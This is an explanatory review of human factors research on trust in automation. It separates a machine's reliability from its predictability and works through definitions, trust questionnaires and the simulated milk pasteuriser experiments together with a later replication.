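# Trust in automated systems: predictability versus reliability

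## What do reliability, predictability and trust mean?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Examples include an autopilot, a car's navigation system and a program that advises a doctor on which patients to follow up. Users seldom understand such systems fully and cannot check everything they do, so they have to decide how far to depend on them.

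Two properties of the machine affect that decision, and people tend to confuse them in everyday speech. A reliable machine usually does its job, while a predictable machine behaves in ways the user can foresee, including when it will fail. A navigation system that loses its signal in every tunnel is predictable to a driver who knows this, but its reliability depends on how many tunnels are on the route. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary based on a survey of experts, distinguishes the two terms because a failure can itself be predictable.

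### Reliability and consistency

Reliability is how often a system does its job correctly under stated conditions over a stated period. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on managing AI risk, adopts an international standard's definition that also specifies a time interval and conditions. For example, if engineers have tested a lane-keeping system only on dry motorways, they don't have a reliability figure for snow.

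The measure of reliability depends on the system's job. Course notes from Central Connecticut State University on Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering* list several measures. Probability of failure on demand suits a system that rarely has to act, such as an airbag. Rate of occurrence of failures suits a system that handles a steady stream of similar requests. Its reciprocal is the mean time to failure, so two failures per thousand hours means an average of 500 hours between failures. For an aid that sorts cases or answers questions, the simplest measure is the share of cases it gets right.

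All of these are averages, and an average carries no information about where the failures fall. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the point about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own: accuracy alone cannot separate an agent that fails on particular, known tasks from one that fails randomly at the same rate. (They count predictability as one part of reliability, a wider use of the word than the one here.)

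Consistency, a further property, is how similarly a system behaves when the same situation recurs. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p* on that task, and computing (2*p* − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds on half the runs. Consistency makes a system's past result on a case a good guide to its next result on the same case, but it helps much less in predicting results on new cases. A program that reads X-rays may give the same wrong answer for an image every time, and the radiologist may still have no idea which image it will get wrong next.

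### Predictability depends on who is predicting, and what

Predictability is how well a given observer can foresee what a system will do, especially when it will fail. The definition includes the observer because the same machine can be predictable to one person and not to another.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's *error boundary* as the function that marks, for each input, whether the system's answer is right. For example, a program that forecasts which patients will return to hospital within a month might be wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and nobody else. A doctor who sees age and blood pressure can learn that rule. If the program is instead right about one in ten of those patients, the boundary is partly *stochastic*, or random, and the doctor can't be sure about any one of them. Errors can also look random when the program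 follows a strict rule, if that rule depends on a measurement the doctor never sees. Patients who differ on that measurement can look identical to the doctor.

Predictability can also fall while reliability improves. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who works for a year with an aid that is right 95% of the time and learns that its advice on elderly patients is safe to follow. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but errs on elderly patients. The new version is more reliable, but the doctor will find it less predictable until they learn which cases it gets wrong.

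*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds the observer into the mathematics. Fix a family *F* of predictors, limited by the data, computing power and other resources available to them. The unpredictability of a system, relative to *F*, is the smallest expected error that any member of *F* can achieve when it forecasts how well the system will do. In the simplest case, where the system either succeeds or fails, this comes to

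unpredictability = min over *f* in *F* of E[(*f*(*x*) − *v*)²],

where *x* is what the predictor knows about the case, *f*(*x*) is its forecast probability of success, and *v* is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. The squared error is known as the Brier score. The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is, so a forecaster who knows the road can do well with that single variable. Another's depends on fog. Two more require both variables, and for the last two no simple rule in winding roads and fog works at all. A buyer who compared the averages would see six equal cars.

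Predictability also depends on which of at least four things the observer is trying to predict: the system's next act, the outcome of its work, the occasions on which it will fail, or its long-run failure rate. A weaker player cannot predict a strong chess program's next move (a player who could would be just as strong) but can predict quite confidently that the program will win. Failure rates can likewise be predictable when individual failures are not. If heads counts as a success for a fair coin, nobody can predict individual tosses with better than 50% accuracy, and the best possible Brier score is 0.25. Yet over 10,000 tosses, the share of heads will fall between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time.

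Different people need different forecasts. An insurer or the manager of a large fleet can often tolerate unpredictable breakdowns if the yearly number is steady. A driver, who has to take over in time, needs to know when a particular breakdown will happen.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as an attitude of counting on an agent, either a person or a machine, to further one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or following the suggested route. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

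Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, give the example of a driver who says that the navigation system is good at finding the best route in rush hour, but then stays on the usual road. They trace much of the confusion in research on trust in AI to a competing definition from management studies. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a *willingness* to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention rather than an attitude. The choice of definition affects what an experiment measures. A questionnaire about how dependable a machine seems measures the attitude, while a log of how often people accept its advice measures reliance, and the two results can conflict.

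Trustworthiness covers the properties of a system that make trusting it appropriate. Lee and See roughly equate it with the automation's capability. They give three grounds for trust (performance, process and purpose) and place both reliability and predictability under performance. Standards bodies define trustworthiness more broadly. ISO/IEC's *Internet of Things (IoT)* (2024) defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. NIST lists safety, security, privacy, fairness and several other characteristics, and treats being "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for trustworthiness. NIST's list omits predictability, which has its own heading, separate from reliability, in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022).

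People can rely on automation too much or too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls overreliance *misuse*, and it can lead people to stop monitoring the automation properly. *Disuse* is the rejection of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

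Three terms from the same review describe how well a person's trust fits the machine:

- **Calibration** is the match between the level of trust and what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which may lead to misuse. Trust below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Someone who gives a score of 7 out of 10 to an aid that is right 60% of the time, and 7.5 to one that is right 95% of the time, has poor resolution.
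- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to particular parts or moments. With high *functional* specificity, a pilot trusts one mode of the autopilot more than another. With high *temporal* specificity, trust rises and falls as conditions change what the system can do.

Specificity depends on predictability. A person who knows that a system is right nine times in ten can have perfectly calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but they can tell which cases it gets wrong only if the failures follow a pattern they can recognise.

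### Two aids with the same record

A small calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose an operator judges a long series of cases and, working alone, is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. Two aids are available.

Aid A is right in 90% of cases. It always fails in the other 10%, and the operator can recognise those cases on sight. So the operator follows A in the 90% and takes the bad cases back. The pair gets

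0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98,

or 98% of cases right.

Aid B is also right in 90% of cases, but its failures are random. The operator's best policy is always to follow B, which gives 90% accuracy. Checking B's answers against the operator's own does not improve on this. If the two make errors independently, B is right and the operator wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so B is more likely to be right when they disagree.

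An observer who can recognise A's bad cases forecasts A perfectly, for a Brier score of 0. The best possible score on B is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An observer who knows only A's overall record would also score 0.09 on A, so the two aids would be equally predictable to that observer.

Even a considerably better random-failure aid loses to A. One that is right 97% of the time yields 97%, a point less. In general, if the predictable aid has reliability *p* and the operator has accuracy *h*, a random-failure aid has to reach

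*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*

to break even. With *h* at 80%, a predictable aid that is right only half the time gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%, which ties with B. (The operator would of course be doing half the work.) The term (1 − *p*)*h* is what predictability adds, and it shrinks to nothing if the operator is no good at the cases the aid cannot do.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system whose failures people can anticipate to one that has few failures but gives no clue when they will come. That seems too strong as a general rule. An aid that fails at random but is right 99% of the time beats A, and when random failures are rare enough, a less reliable aid can't make up the difference by being predictable.

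The formula also leans on several assumptions, and some of them are demanding:

- The operator recognises every bad case, in time, and never takes back a good one. If the operator spots only half of A's failures, the result drops to 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 94%, and the 97% aid wins.
- The operator is as good on the bad cases as on the rest. Machines may well fail on cases that are hard for everyone. If the operator gets only 30% of those right, the pair manages 93%.
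- The pattern of failure holds still. The doctor whose aid changed overnight would have been following it in exactly the wrong places.
- Taking a case back costs nothing, and every error costs the same.

Real tasks often don't meet the last of these conditions, and sometimes this makes predictability matter more. Bansal and colleagues designed an experimental game in which a player earns 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for doing the task alone. The aid starts out right 80% of the time. A player who cannot foresee its errors gains nothing from it on average, because always accepting earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round, the same as doing the task alone. Knowing exactly when the aid errs raises the average to 3.2 cents.

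People who can predict a system's failures can also use that knowledge to avoid them, not just to decide when to take over. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study with a strategy game in which the researchers had planted specific failures in the AI. For example, it failed whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this rule could lure the enemies elsewhere and keep using the AI. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *validity envelope* for the conditions under which one can predict that a system will work, and these players were trying to stay inside it. A system that is far from robust can still be useful to people who know its envelope.

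An aid that answers yes-or-no questions and is always wrong has a reliability of zero but is perfectly predictable. It is also very useful, because the operator can reverse each answer and be right every time. The same method would raise aid A from 98% to 100% on yes-or-no questions. It fails where there are many possible answers, because an operator who knows that one is wrong still doesn't know which is right. Most systems that always fail, such as a lift that never moves, are also predictable but have no such use.

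At the other extreme, a system that almost never fails is predictable in a weak sense, because "it will work" is nearly always a correct forecast. Its rare failures may still come without warning, so the table below sorts machines by whether a user can foresee their failures. The calculator example comes from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which notes that a calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's and that people rely on it without hesitation because it behaves as they expect.

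| | User can foresee the failures | User cannot foresee the failures |
|---|---|---|
| **High reliability** | A pocket calculator: right on ordinary sums, with a known limit on the number of digits | A hard disk that runs for years and then dies without warning |
| **Low reliability** | A clock that always runs ten minutes fast | A worn charging cable that works on some days and not on others |

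## How did predictability enter the study of trust in machines?

The first researchers to study trust in machines borrowed their theories from work on trust between people. Predictability came from one of those theories, a model of how couples come to trust each other. That model did not include a success rate, and later researchers have never quite settled how predictability and reliability are related.

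### Theories of trust between people

Bernard Barber, a sociologist, divided trust into three expectations in *The Logic and Limits of Trust* (1983). *Persistence* is the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue, with physical laws still holding tomorrow and most people behaving decently. *Competence* is the expectation that people will do their jobs with skill. *Fiduciary responsibility* is the expectation that people with a duty to others will put those others' interests first. Persistence comes closest to predictability, but it concerns the order of the world as a whole. Expecting competence doesn't require predicting what someone will do, since a patient can expect skill from a surgeon without knowing her next step.

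The psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna (1985) proposed that the basis of trust in a close relationship changes over time. The first basis is *predictability*, which partners judge from each other's past behaviour. Someone who has always phoned when they were late, for example, will probably phone if they are late tonight. Later, partners judge each other's character as well as their actions, and trust rests on *dependability*, the sense that the other person is honest or caring by nature. This requires some experience of risk, because a partner who has never had the chance to let you down has given little evidence of being dependable. *Faith* develops last and is confidence, "beyond the available evidence", about situations the couple has never faced.

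Later accounts of this model disagree about what predictability is. Lee and See describe it as how well one can anticipate a partner's behaviour, and they place consistency under dependability. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee's 2020 thesis at the University of Tsukuba, places consistency under predictability. The difference matters because someone can be perfectly consistent and still be hard to anticipate, if their partner has not yet worked out the pattern.

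Neither account mentions how often the partner gets things right, which would be an odd measure for couples, since a partner produces no output that anyone could mark as correct or incorrect. Pumps and autopilots do produce such output, so a theory of trust between couples had to add the success rate when it was applied to machines.

### Muir's table

Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, trace experiments on trust in machines back to the doctoral research of Bonnie Muir at Toronto. In papers of 1987 and 1994, Muir crossed Barber's three expectations with the three stages from Rempel and colleagues. The result, which Jieun Lee reproduces in full, is a table of what a person might expect of a machine (or of another person). In shortened form:

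| | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persistence** | Events obey natural laws; people and computers act decently | Nature is lawful; people and computers are decent by nature | The laws will hold; people and computers will stay decent |
| **Technical competence** | It behaves predictably | It has a dependable nature | It will go on being dependable |
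| **Fiduciary responsibility** | It always acts responsibly | It has a responsible nature | It will go on being responsible |

Muir defined a machine's predictability as the perceived consistency of its actions in a given situation. Dependability is the judgement that one can count on the machine as a whole, and faith is the expectation that it will cope with future situations for which there is no evidence yet. She expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to grow in that order, as it would between romantic partners. She and Neville Moray later tested this in a simulated milk pasteurising plant.

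The first cell in the technical competence row requires only that the machine behave predictably. A set of bathroom scales that always reads two kilos too heavy would meet this requirement, but few people would call such scales competent. The table has no separate column for how often the machine is right, so the success rate has to fit somewhere between the competence row and the dependability column.

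### Sheridan's list

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, drew up a list of grounds for trust in a 1988 paper on military command and control systems. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, restates the seven entries:

- statistical reliability, or lack of errors
- usefulness for what matters most
- robustness, the ability to handle variations of the task
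- understandability, or how clearly the user can see what the automation is doing and why
- explication of intent, which means telling the user what it will do next
- familiarity to the user
- the user's dependence on it, compared with other ways of doing the job

Sheridan's list does not include predictability, although understandability and explication of intent both come close to it. When he compared the list with six attributes from Muir and Moray, he called predictability "akin to understandability", because users who understand how automation works can predict what it will do. That is often true, but a user can have one without the other. An engineer may know exactly how a slot machine works and still be unable to say when it will pay out. A driver whose navigation system fails in tunnels can predict the failure without knowing anything about satellites.

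Sheridan appears to make a slip in the same comparison. He writes that both lists "include predictability", but it is not among his own seven entries. The first shared attribute should be reliability.

He also points out that how much each ground for trust matters depends on the job. The mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor to shut it down acts rarely, instantly and without an operator. He considers reliability critical for that mechanism and nearly everything else on the list irrelevant. A maintenance engineer might disagree, since someone can repair a foreseeable fault before the rods are needed. An espresso machine, by contrast, may work perfectly and still go back to the shop because its owner cannot work out how to use it.

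Sheridan defines trust in automation as a propensity to submit to "vulnerability and unpredictability" and use the machine anyway. On this definition, people need trust when they can't predict what the machine will do, whereas Muir treats predictability as one of the bases of trust.

### Performance, process and purpose

John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) replaced Muir's three terms with their own. By Jieun Lee's account, predictability became *performance*, dependability became *process* and faith became *purpose*. Muir's 1994 paper came out after theirs, although she had done her work first. Lee and Moray drew on her questionnaire, but "performance" ordinarily refers to how well a machine does its job, whereas "predictability" refers to whether one knows what it will do.

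Lee and See made the terms performance, process and purpose standard. In their review, performance covers what the automation does and has done. Process covers how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation. Purpose covers why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. To show that the scheme was general, they sorted each ground of trust named in fourteen earlier works, mostly about people, under one of the three headings. Barber's competence goes under performance, his persistence under process and his fiduciary responsibility under purpose. The list also includes Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who deliberately left predictability out of their three grounds (ability, integrity and benevolence).

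Predictability turns up in several places in this one review:

- The text puts it under performance, next to reliability and ability.
- The text also names predictability as the first stage in the model by Rempel and colleagues, but the table enters that stage as "reliability".
- The table files predictability under process when it comes from a different work, by Jennings (1967).
- Consistency, which Muir had used to define predictability, also goes under process in the table, as one of the grounds named by Butler and Cantrell (1984).

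Some of this looks like inconsistency, and a reader who worked only from the table would think that Rempel and colleagues had written about reliability. But predictability is also hard to place under one heading because performance, process and purpose are kinds of information about a machine, and a person can use more than one kind to predict what it will do. A driver who notices that a lane-keeping system drops out whenever the road is wet can use that knowledge of performance to predict what will happen on the next wet road. Another driver, who learns that the system follows painted lines with a camera, knows something about its process and has reason to expect trouble on a snow-covered road as well, even without ever having driven the car in snow. Lee and See say that people infer process from performance and performance from process.

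Reliability is much more closely tied to performance than predictability is. One can estimate a machine's success rate from its design, but people usually find it by counting how often the machine succeeds.

Lee and See do not discuss how grouping reliability and predictability under performance affects what their scheme implies about the stability of trust. They report that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds and can be volatile when it rests on one. If reliability and predictability count as a single ground, a pilot who trusts an autopilot for both reasons has only one ground for trust. But if they are separate grounds, the pilot might keep trusting the autopilot after its failure rate rises, as long as the failures still come when expected. The scheme does not show which is right, because it does not separate the two properties.

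Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed 127 experimental studies from 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013, and sorted the findings into three layers of trust. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Situational* trust varies with circumstances such as workload and risk. *Learned* trust comes from knowledge and experience of the system. Their model divides learned trust into an earlier part, based on what a person knows or has heard before using the system, and a later part, based on what they learn while using it. The later part lists reliability, predictability and dependability as separate features of the system's performance. But the knowledge that makes a system predictable to one user and not to another is in the earlier part, with factors like reputation and experience with similar technology.

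People who worked on particular systems sometimes drew the distinction more clearly than the theorists did. In their review, Kelly and colleagues list predictability and reliability as separate dimensions of trust. They also describe Simpson's work (1992, 1995) on naval command systems, which found that accuracy and predictability were the most important influences on trust. Simpson concluded that a system has to be competent and also has to let operators predict "the pattern of its accuracy", which is very close to predictability as the ability to foresee failures. Kelly and colleagues also report that air traffic controllers in Europe had come to rely on short-term conflict alert, a tool that warns when two aircraft are getting too close, although it had known reliability problems. Their explanation is that controllers will trust a tool if they understand its limitations and can see the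 benefit of using it.

### What the questionnaires ask

Most of the evidence on trust comes from questionnaires, and the simplest of these cannot separate predictability from reliability. Lee and Moray, for example, asked operators to rate their overall trust in the system from 1 to 10, and a single rating doesn't show the reasons behind it.

Muir and Moray (1996) went into more detail. Their operators answered each question by marking a line that ran from "not at all" to "extremely high". In the version that Jieun Lee gives, three of the questions are:

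- **Predictability:** "To what extent can the pump's behavior be predicted from moment to moment?"
- **Reliability over time:** does the pump react in the same way whenever the same conditions come up?
- **Dependability:** "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?"

The labels are misleading. The question on reliability over time is about consistency, so a pump that jams every time the milk is too cold would score well on it. The question on dependability is closer to reliability in the usual engineering sense, and so is another on whether the pump performs its function properly, which is labelled competence. The question on predictability is about foresight, but only of the pump's next movement. An operator might be able to predict each movement for weeks and still have no idea when the pump will break down.

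Later scales were developed quite differently. Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) collected words that people connect with trust and distrust, asked how closely each word was related to them, and then had people judge how similar pairs of words were. Users of the resulting scale rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Five are hostile, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are favourable. Reliability was among the words most closely related to trust in general, trust in people and trust in machines, and the scale includes a statement about it but none about predictability.

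Madsen and Gregor (2000) asked experienced computer users what made them trust a computer, and compared the answers with existing theories. Their scale has 25 statements under five headings: perceived reliability, perceived technical competence, perceived understandability, faith and personal attachment. Chancey and colleagues (2017) adapted the scale to fit Lee and See's scheme, turning perceived reliability into performance, understandability into process and faith into purpose.

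Two other scales do include predictability. Moritz Körber's questionnaire (2019) has six subscales. One combines reliability with competence, and another combines understanding with predictability. Robert Hoffman and colleagues (2023) wrote a short scale for AI systems that explain their outputs. It has one statement about predictable outputs and another about reliability.

| Questionnaire | Where reliability goes | Where predictability goes |
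|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray (1996) | Mainly the competence and dependability questions | One question, about moment-to-moment behaviour |
| Jian and colleagues (2000) | One statement | Nowhere |
| Madsen and Gregor (2000) | Its own heading, which also covers consistency | One statement, under understandability |
| Chancey and colleagues (2017) | Performance | Performance by definition, but Madsen and Gregor's understandability heading became process |
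| Körber (2019) | With competence | With understanding |
| Hoffman and colleagues (2023) | One statement | One statement |

In Madsen and Gregor's only statement on foresight, as Kelly and colleagues print it, the user claims to know what will happen next time "because I understand how it behaves". This combines two claims, that the user can predict the system and that the user understands it. A user who has learned from experience that the system struggles with long documents, but doesn't know why, can agree only with the first.

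The confusion in Lee and See's review carries over to the scale from Chancey and colleagues. Its "performance" heading stands for "predictability or ability", yet the heading that originally held the statement about foresight is now called "process". If performance ratings rise in an experiment that uses this scale, the researcher can't tell whether people found the machine more accurate or more predictable.

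Work on trust scales for AI has not yet separated predictability from reliability. Researchers have cut the Jian scale to three statements for quick use with AI systems, but the short version omits predictability because the full scale does. Hoffman and colleagues' scale has one statement for each property, but both count toward a single trust score.

### Do the scales measure the same thing?

Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the Jian and Chancey scales directly. They pooled data from four experiments with 129 students at Old Dominion University. The students did a tracking task with a joystick in a simple flight simulator while an imperfect alarm system helped them watch a set of gauges. They rated their trust in the alarm on both scales.

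Factor analysis finds groups of questions that people answer alike. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers propose the groups beforehand and check how well the answers fit. Because each student gave ratings more than once, the team used a multilevel analysis, which modelled differences between students separately from changes within each student across trials. They proposed three groups for the Chancey scale (performance, process and purpose) and two for the Jian scale (trust and distrust). They then placed an overall trust factor above the groups in each scale and estimated how strongly the two overall factors were correlated.

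The results supported the proposed groups, but the two overall factors were only weakly related, mostly because of the hostile statements in the Jian scale. Ratings of trust on that scale predicted all three Chancey factors, with small to medium effects, but ratings of distrust predicted none of them. So distrust seems to differ from low trust, and a person can have confidence in a system while being wary of it.

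Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension, so many researchers have reversed the scores on the distrust items and added all the items into one total. But Spain and colleagues (2008) found two factors in Jian's scale, and the US Army Research Laboratory has re-analysed data on trust in machines with a two-factor version. The case against using a single total now looks strong.

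The choice of scale can change the result of an experiment. In one of the four experiments that Yamani and colleagues used, some students had two tasks to do at once and others had three. The students with three tasks reported more trust in the alarm on the Jian scale, but about the same trust on the Chancey scale. In another experiment, the alarm was right 70% of the time throughout, but students rated its performance and process lower when the tracking task got harder. Their ratings of purpose did not change. A performance rating therefore partly reflects how much difficulty the user is having, as well as how reliable the machine is.

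The study gives good evidence that trust is distinct from distrust, and that performance, process and purpose are distinct from one another. However, it tested only students at one university, with one kind of simulator and one kind of alarm. A bigger limitation for this question is that neither scale has a separate predictability factor, so even a larger sample could not have shown whether people distinguish predictability from reliability.

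### Why the ratings overlap

Muir and Moray's questions can at least be compared one by one. Jieun Lee did this in a replication of their experiment, with usable data from nine students, and checked how far the ratings overlapped. The measure is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²),

where *R*² is the share of the variation in one rating that the other ratings account for. Lee treated a value above 10 as a problem, which means that the others account for more than 90% of the variation and the rating adds very little of its own. At two of the four points in the experiment, ratings of predictability and dependability overlapped too much to go into the same analysis. Ratings of competence and responsibility also moved together, with an overall correlation of 0.79.

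The ratings may have overlapped because people form a general impression of a machine and then give much the same answer to every question about it, but the evidence for this is thin. With nine people, one or two unusual answers can shift such a figure a long way. The pump also had no fault at one of the two points where the ratings overlapped, so people had good reason to call it both predictable and dependable.

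Faulty machines can produce the same overlap if their faults are random. For a machine that succeeds with probability *p* and fails at random, the lowest possible Brier score (the squared error of the best forecast) is *p*(1 − *p*). At 70% reliability this is 0.21, and at 95% it is 0.0475. Above 50%, every gain in reliability also makes the machine more predictable. If an experimenter gives people several such machines that differ only in how often they fail, even a perfect judge would rank them in the same order on both properties. The two ratings would therefore correlate however carefully the experimenter worded the questions.

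To test whether a questionnaire measures predictability separately from reliability, a researcher would have to vary the pattern of failures while holding the failure rate fixed, and give people enough time to learn the pattern. Aids A and B from the earlier calculation would work, because they fail equally often but only A's failures can be foreseen. If the questions are sound, answers about reliability should be about the same for both aids, while answers about predictability should differ greatly.

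## Do people trust a machine more when its faults are predictable?

Many human factors researchers would say that people trust a machine more when its faults are predictable. Lee and See concluded in their review that the damage a fault does to trust depends as much on its predictability as on its size, and that a small fault with unpredictable results does more harm than a large constant one. Most of the support for this comes from experiments in which a handful of people ran a simulated dairy's pasteurising plant and rated how much they trusted its pump. A replication in Japan did not find the same pattern for pump faults, and experiments with other tasks suggest that the effect of predictability depends largely on whether the user can do anything about a fault they see coming.

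### The pasteuriser

In the simulation, raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurised. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk goes back to the vat. Operators try to pasteurise as much as possible without letting the vat run dry. They set the heater by hand, but they can control the pump either by typing in each new flow rate or by switching to an automatic mode that matches the pump to the milk coming in.

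Experimenters can make the pump overshoot the requested rate by the same percentage every time (a *constant* fault) or miss it by a random amount each time (a *variable* fault). Operators who have noticed that the pump runs 10% fast can compensate by requesting a lower rate. They cannot correct for a random error, because they don't know its size or direction until it has happened.

### How trust falls and recovers

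Lee and Moray (1992) used the plant to study how trust changes during a continuing fault. Trust dropped when the fault appeared, then partly recovered even though the fault was still there. In his dissertation on the same plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), John Lee reports that both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials rather than all at once.

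Lee and See say that trust recovers because operators come to understand a lasting fault and learn to work around it. The recovery is incomplete, they suggest, because an operator who has switched to manual control can no longer see how the automatic controller is behaving and so doesn't notice if it improves.

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings:

*T*ₜ = 0.570 *T*ₜ₋₁ − 0.740 *F*ₜ + 0.296 *F*ₜ₋₁ + 0.062 *P*ₜ − 0.013 *P*ₜ₋₁

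Here *T* is trust on the 1 to 10 scale, *P* is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible, and *F* is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (an error of 15%) to 4 (an error of 35%). The subscript *t* − 1 marks the value on the previous trial. Because of the first term, a bit over half of any change in trust carries over to the next trial.

If the largest fault occurs for a single trial and performance does not change, trust drops by 0.740 × 4, or about 3 points. On the next trial it is only half a point below its old level, and the gap then shrinks by 43% each trial. If the fault persists instead, trust is 3 points down on the first trial, 3.5 on the second and 3.7 on the third, and it levels off about 4.1 points down.

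In the equation, trust recovers from a lasting fault only if performance, *P*, improves. If the fault also lowers the plant's performance by 20 points, trust eventually settles about 6.4 points lower. If the operator then learns to make up the lost output, trust recovers 2.3 of those points.

The equation has no term for predictability. A pump that always runs 15% fast and a pump that is randomly 15% fast or slow both get the value *F* = 1. In this model, a predictable fault can do less harm only through better performance, because operators can compensate for an error they know about. That is a plausible account of why predictability might matter, but it leaves out any value people place on predictability itself.

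### Constant and variable faults

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, compared constant and variable faults directly. They varied the pump and its display, which could show the true flow rate, a rate that was off by a constant percentage, or a rate with random error. By Jieun Lee's account, faults in both the pump and the display affected overall trust. Trust tended to grow with experience when the pump worked properly or had a constant fault, but not when the fault was variable. This result is the strongest support for Lee and See, and it fits the idea that people can get used to a fault they have learned to expect.

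Muir and Moray also report that, in the same experiments, any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. This fits poorly with the equation above, which implies that people would forgive harmless faults. People based their ratings mainly on how competent the machine seemed. Distrust spread from one function of the pump to another function of the same pump, but not to independent parts of the plant.

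Lee and See also cite Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) for their conclusion, but that work seems to bear mostly on reliability. Elsewhere in the review they cite it for the claim that trust falls steeply when reliability drops below 90%. Other researchers put that level at 70% or 60%. The same three researchers also published a related experiment, *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999), on automation that can take over decisions when time is short. Trust was high when the automation was reliable and low when it was not. Trust also fell when the person disagreed with the automation, even if the automation was right.

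The last finding is relevant to predictability, although the experiment did not compare constant faults with random ones. A correct answer that the user did not expect can reduce trust much as an error does. Lee and See similarly say that a gap between what operators expect and what the automation does can undermine trust even when the automation performs well.

### The replication

Jieun Lee reprogrammed the plant and repeated Muir and Moray's experiment at the University of Tsukuba. The work also appeared in a journal as *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021). She recruited twelve male students, which she says is more than the original experiment had. They trained for at least eight sessions and then ran nine versions of the plant, one for each combination of three pump conditions and three display conditions. Three students let the vat run dry and crashed the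 plant, so the analysis covers nine people.

The students rated overall trust from 0 to 100. The averages were:

| | Honest display | Constant display error | Variable display error | All displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pump works properly** | 83.8 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| **Constant pump fault** | 80.2 | 75.9 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
| **Variable pump fault** | 84.9 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| **All pumps** | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 | |

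The type of pump fault had no significant main effect on trust, so the averages are weak evidence, but they run counter to Lee and See's conclusion: people trusted the pump with the variable fault as much as the sound one, and trusted the pump with the constant fault about four points less. Trust also changed over time differently than in the original study. It rose slightly over the four runs with a sound pump or a variable fault, but not with a constant fault.

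The display results look more like what Lee and See would expect. Trust was highest with the accurate display, lower with the constant error, and lowest with the variable display. Only the difference between the accurate and variable displays was significant, and with nine people it would not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The pump and display results may differ because operators can see a display jump around but may not notice a pump missing its target by a litre or so.

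There are several reasons not to treat the pump result as a refutation:

- **The faults were very different sizes.** The constant fault was always 10%. The variable fault had a standard deviation of 2%, so the typical error was about 1.6% and an error of 10% would almost never happen. If the larger constant fault had still done less harm, that would have been strong evidence for predictability. Since it did not, its size may have cancelled out whatever its predictability was worth.
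- **The constant fault cost more milk.** Scores averaged 90.8 with the constant fault and about 95 with either the variable fault or none. The students cared a lot about their scores, according to interviews afterwards, so they may have marked the pump down for the lost output.
- **The constant fault may not have been predictable to the students.** Nine of the twelve said they had noticed errors, but they could not describe how the pump's errors differed from the display's.
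- **The errors may have been harder to see than in Toronto.** Lee set the default flow at 20 litres per second, but a screenshot of the original plant shows 80. A 10% error is 2 litres per second on her plant and 8 on the original.

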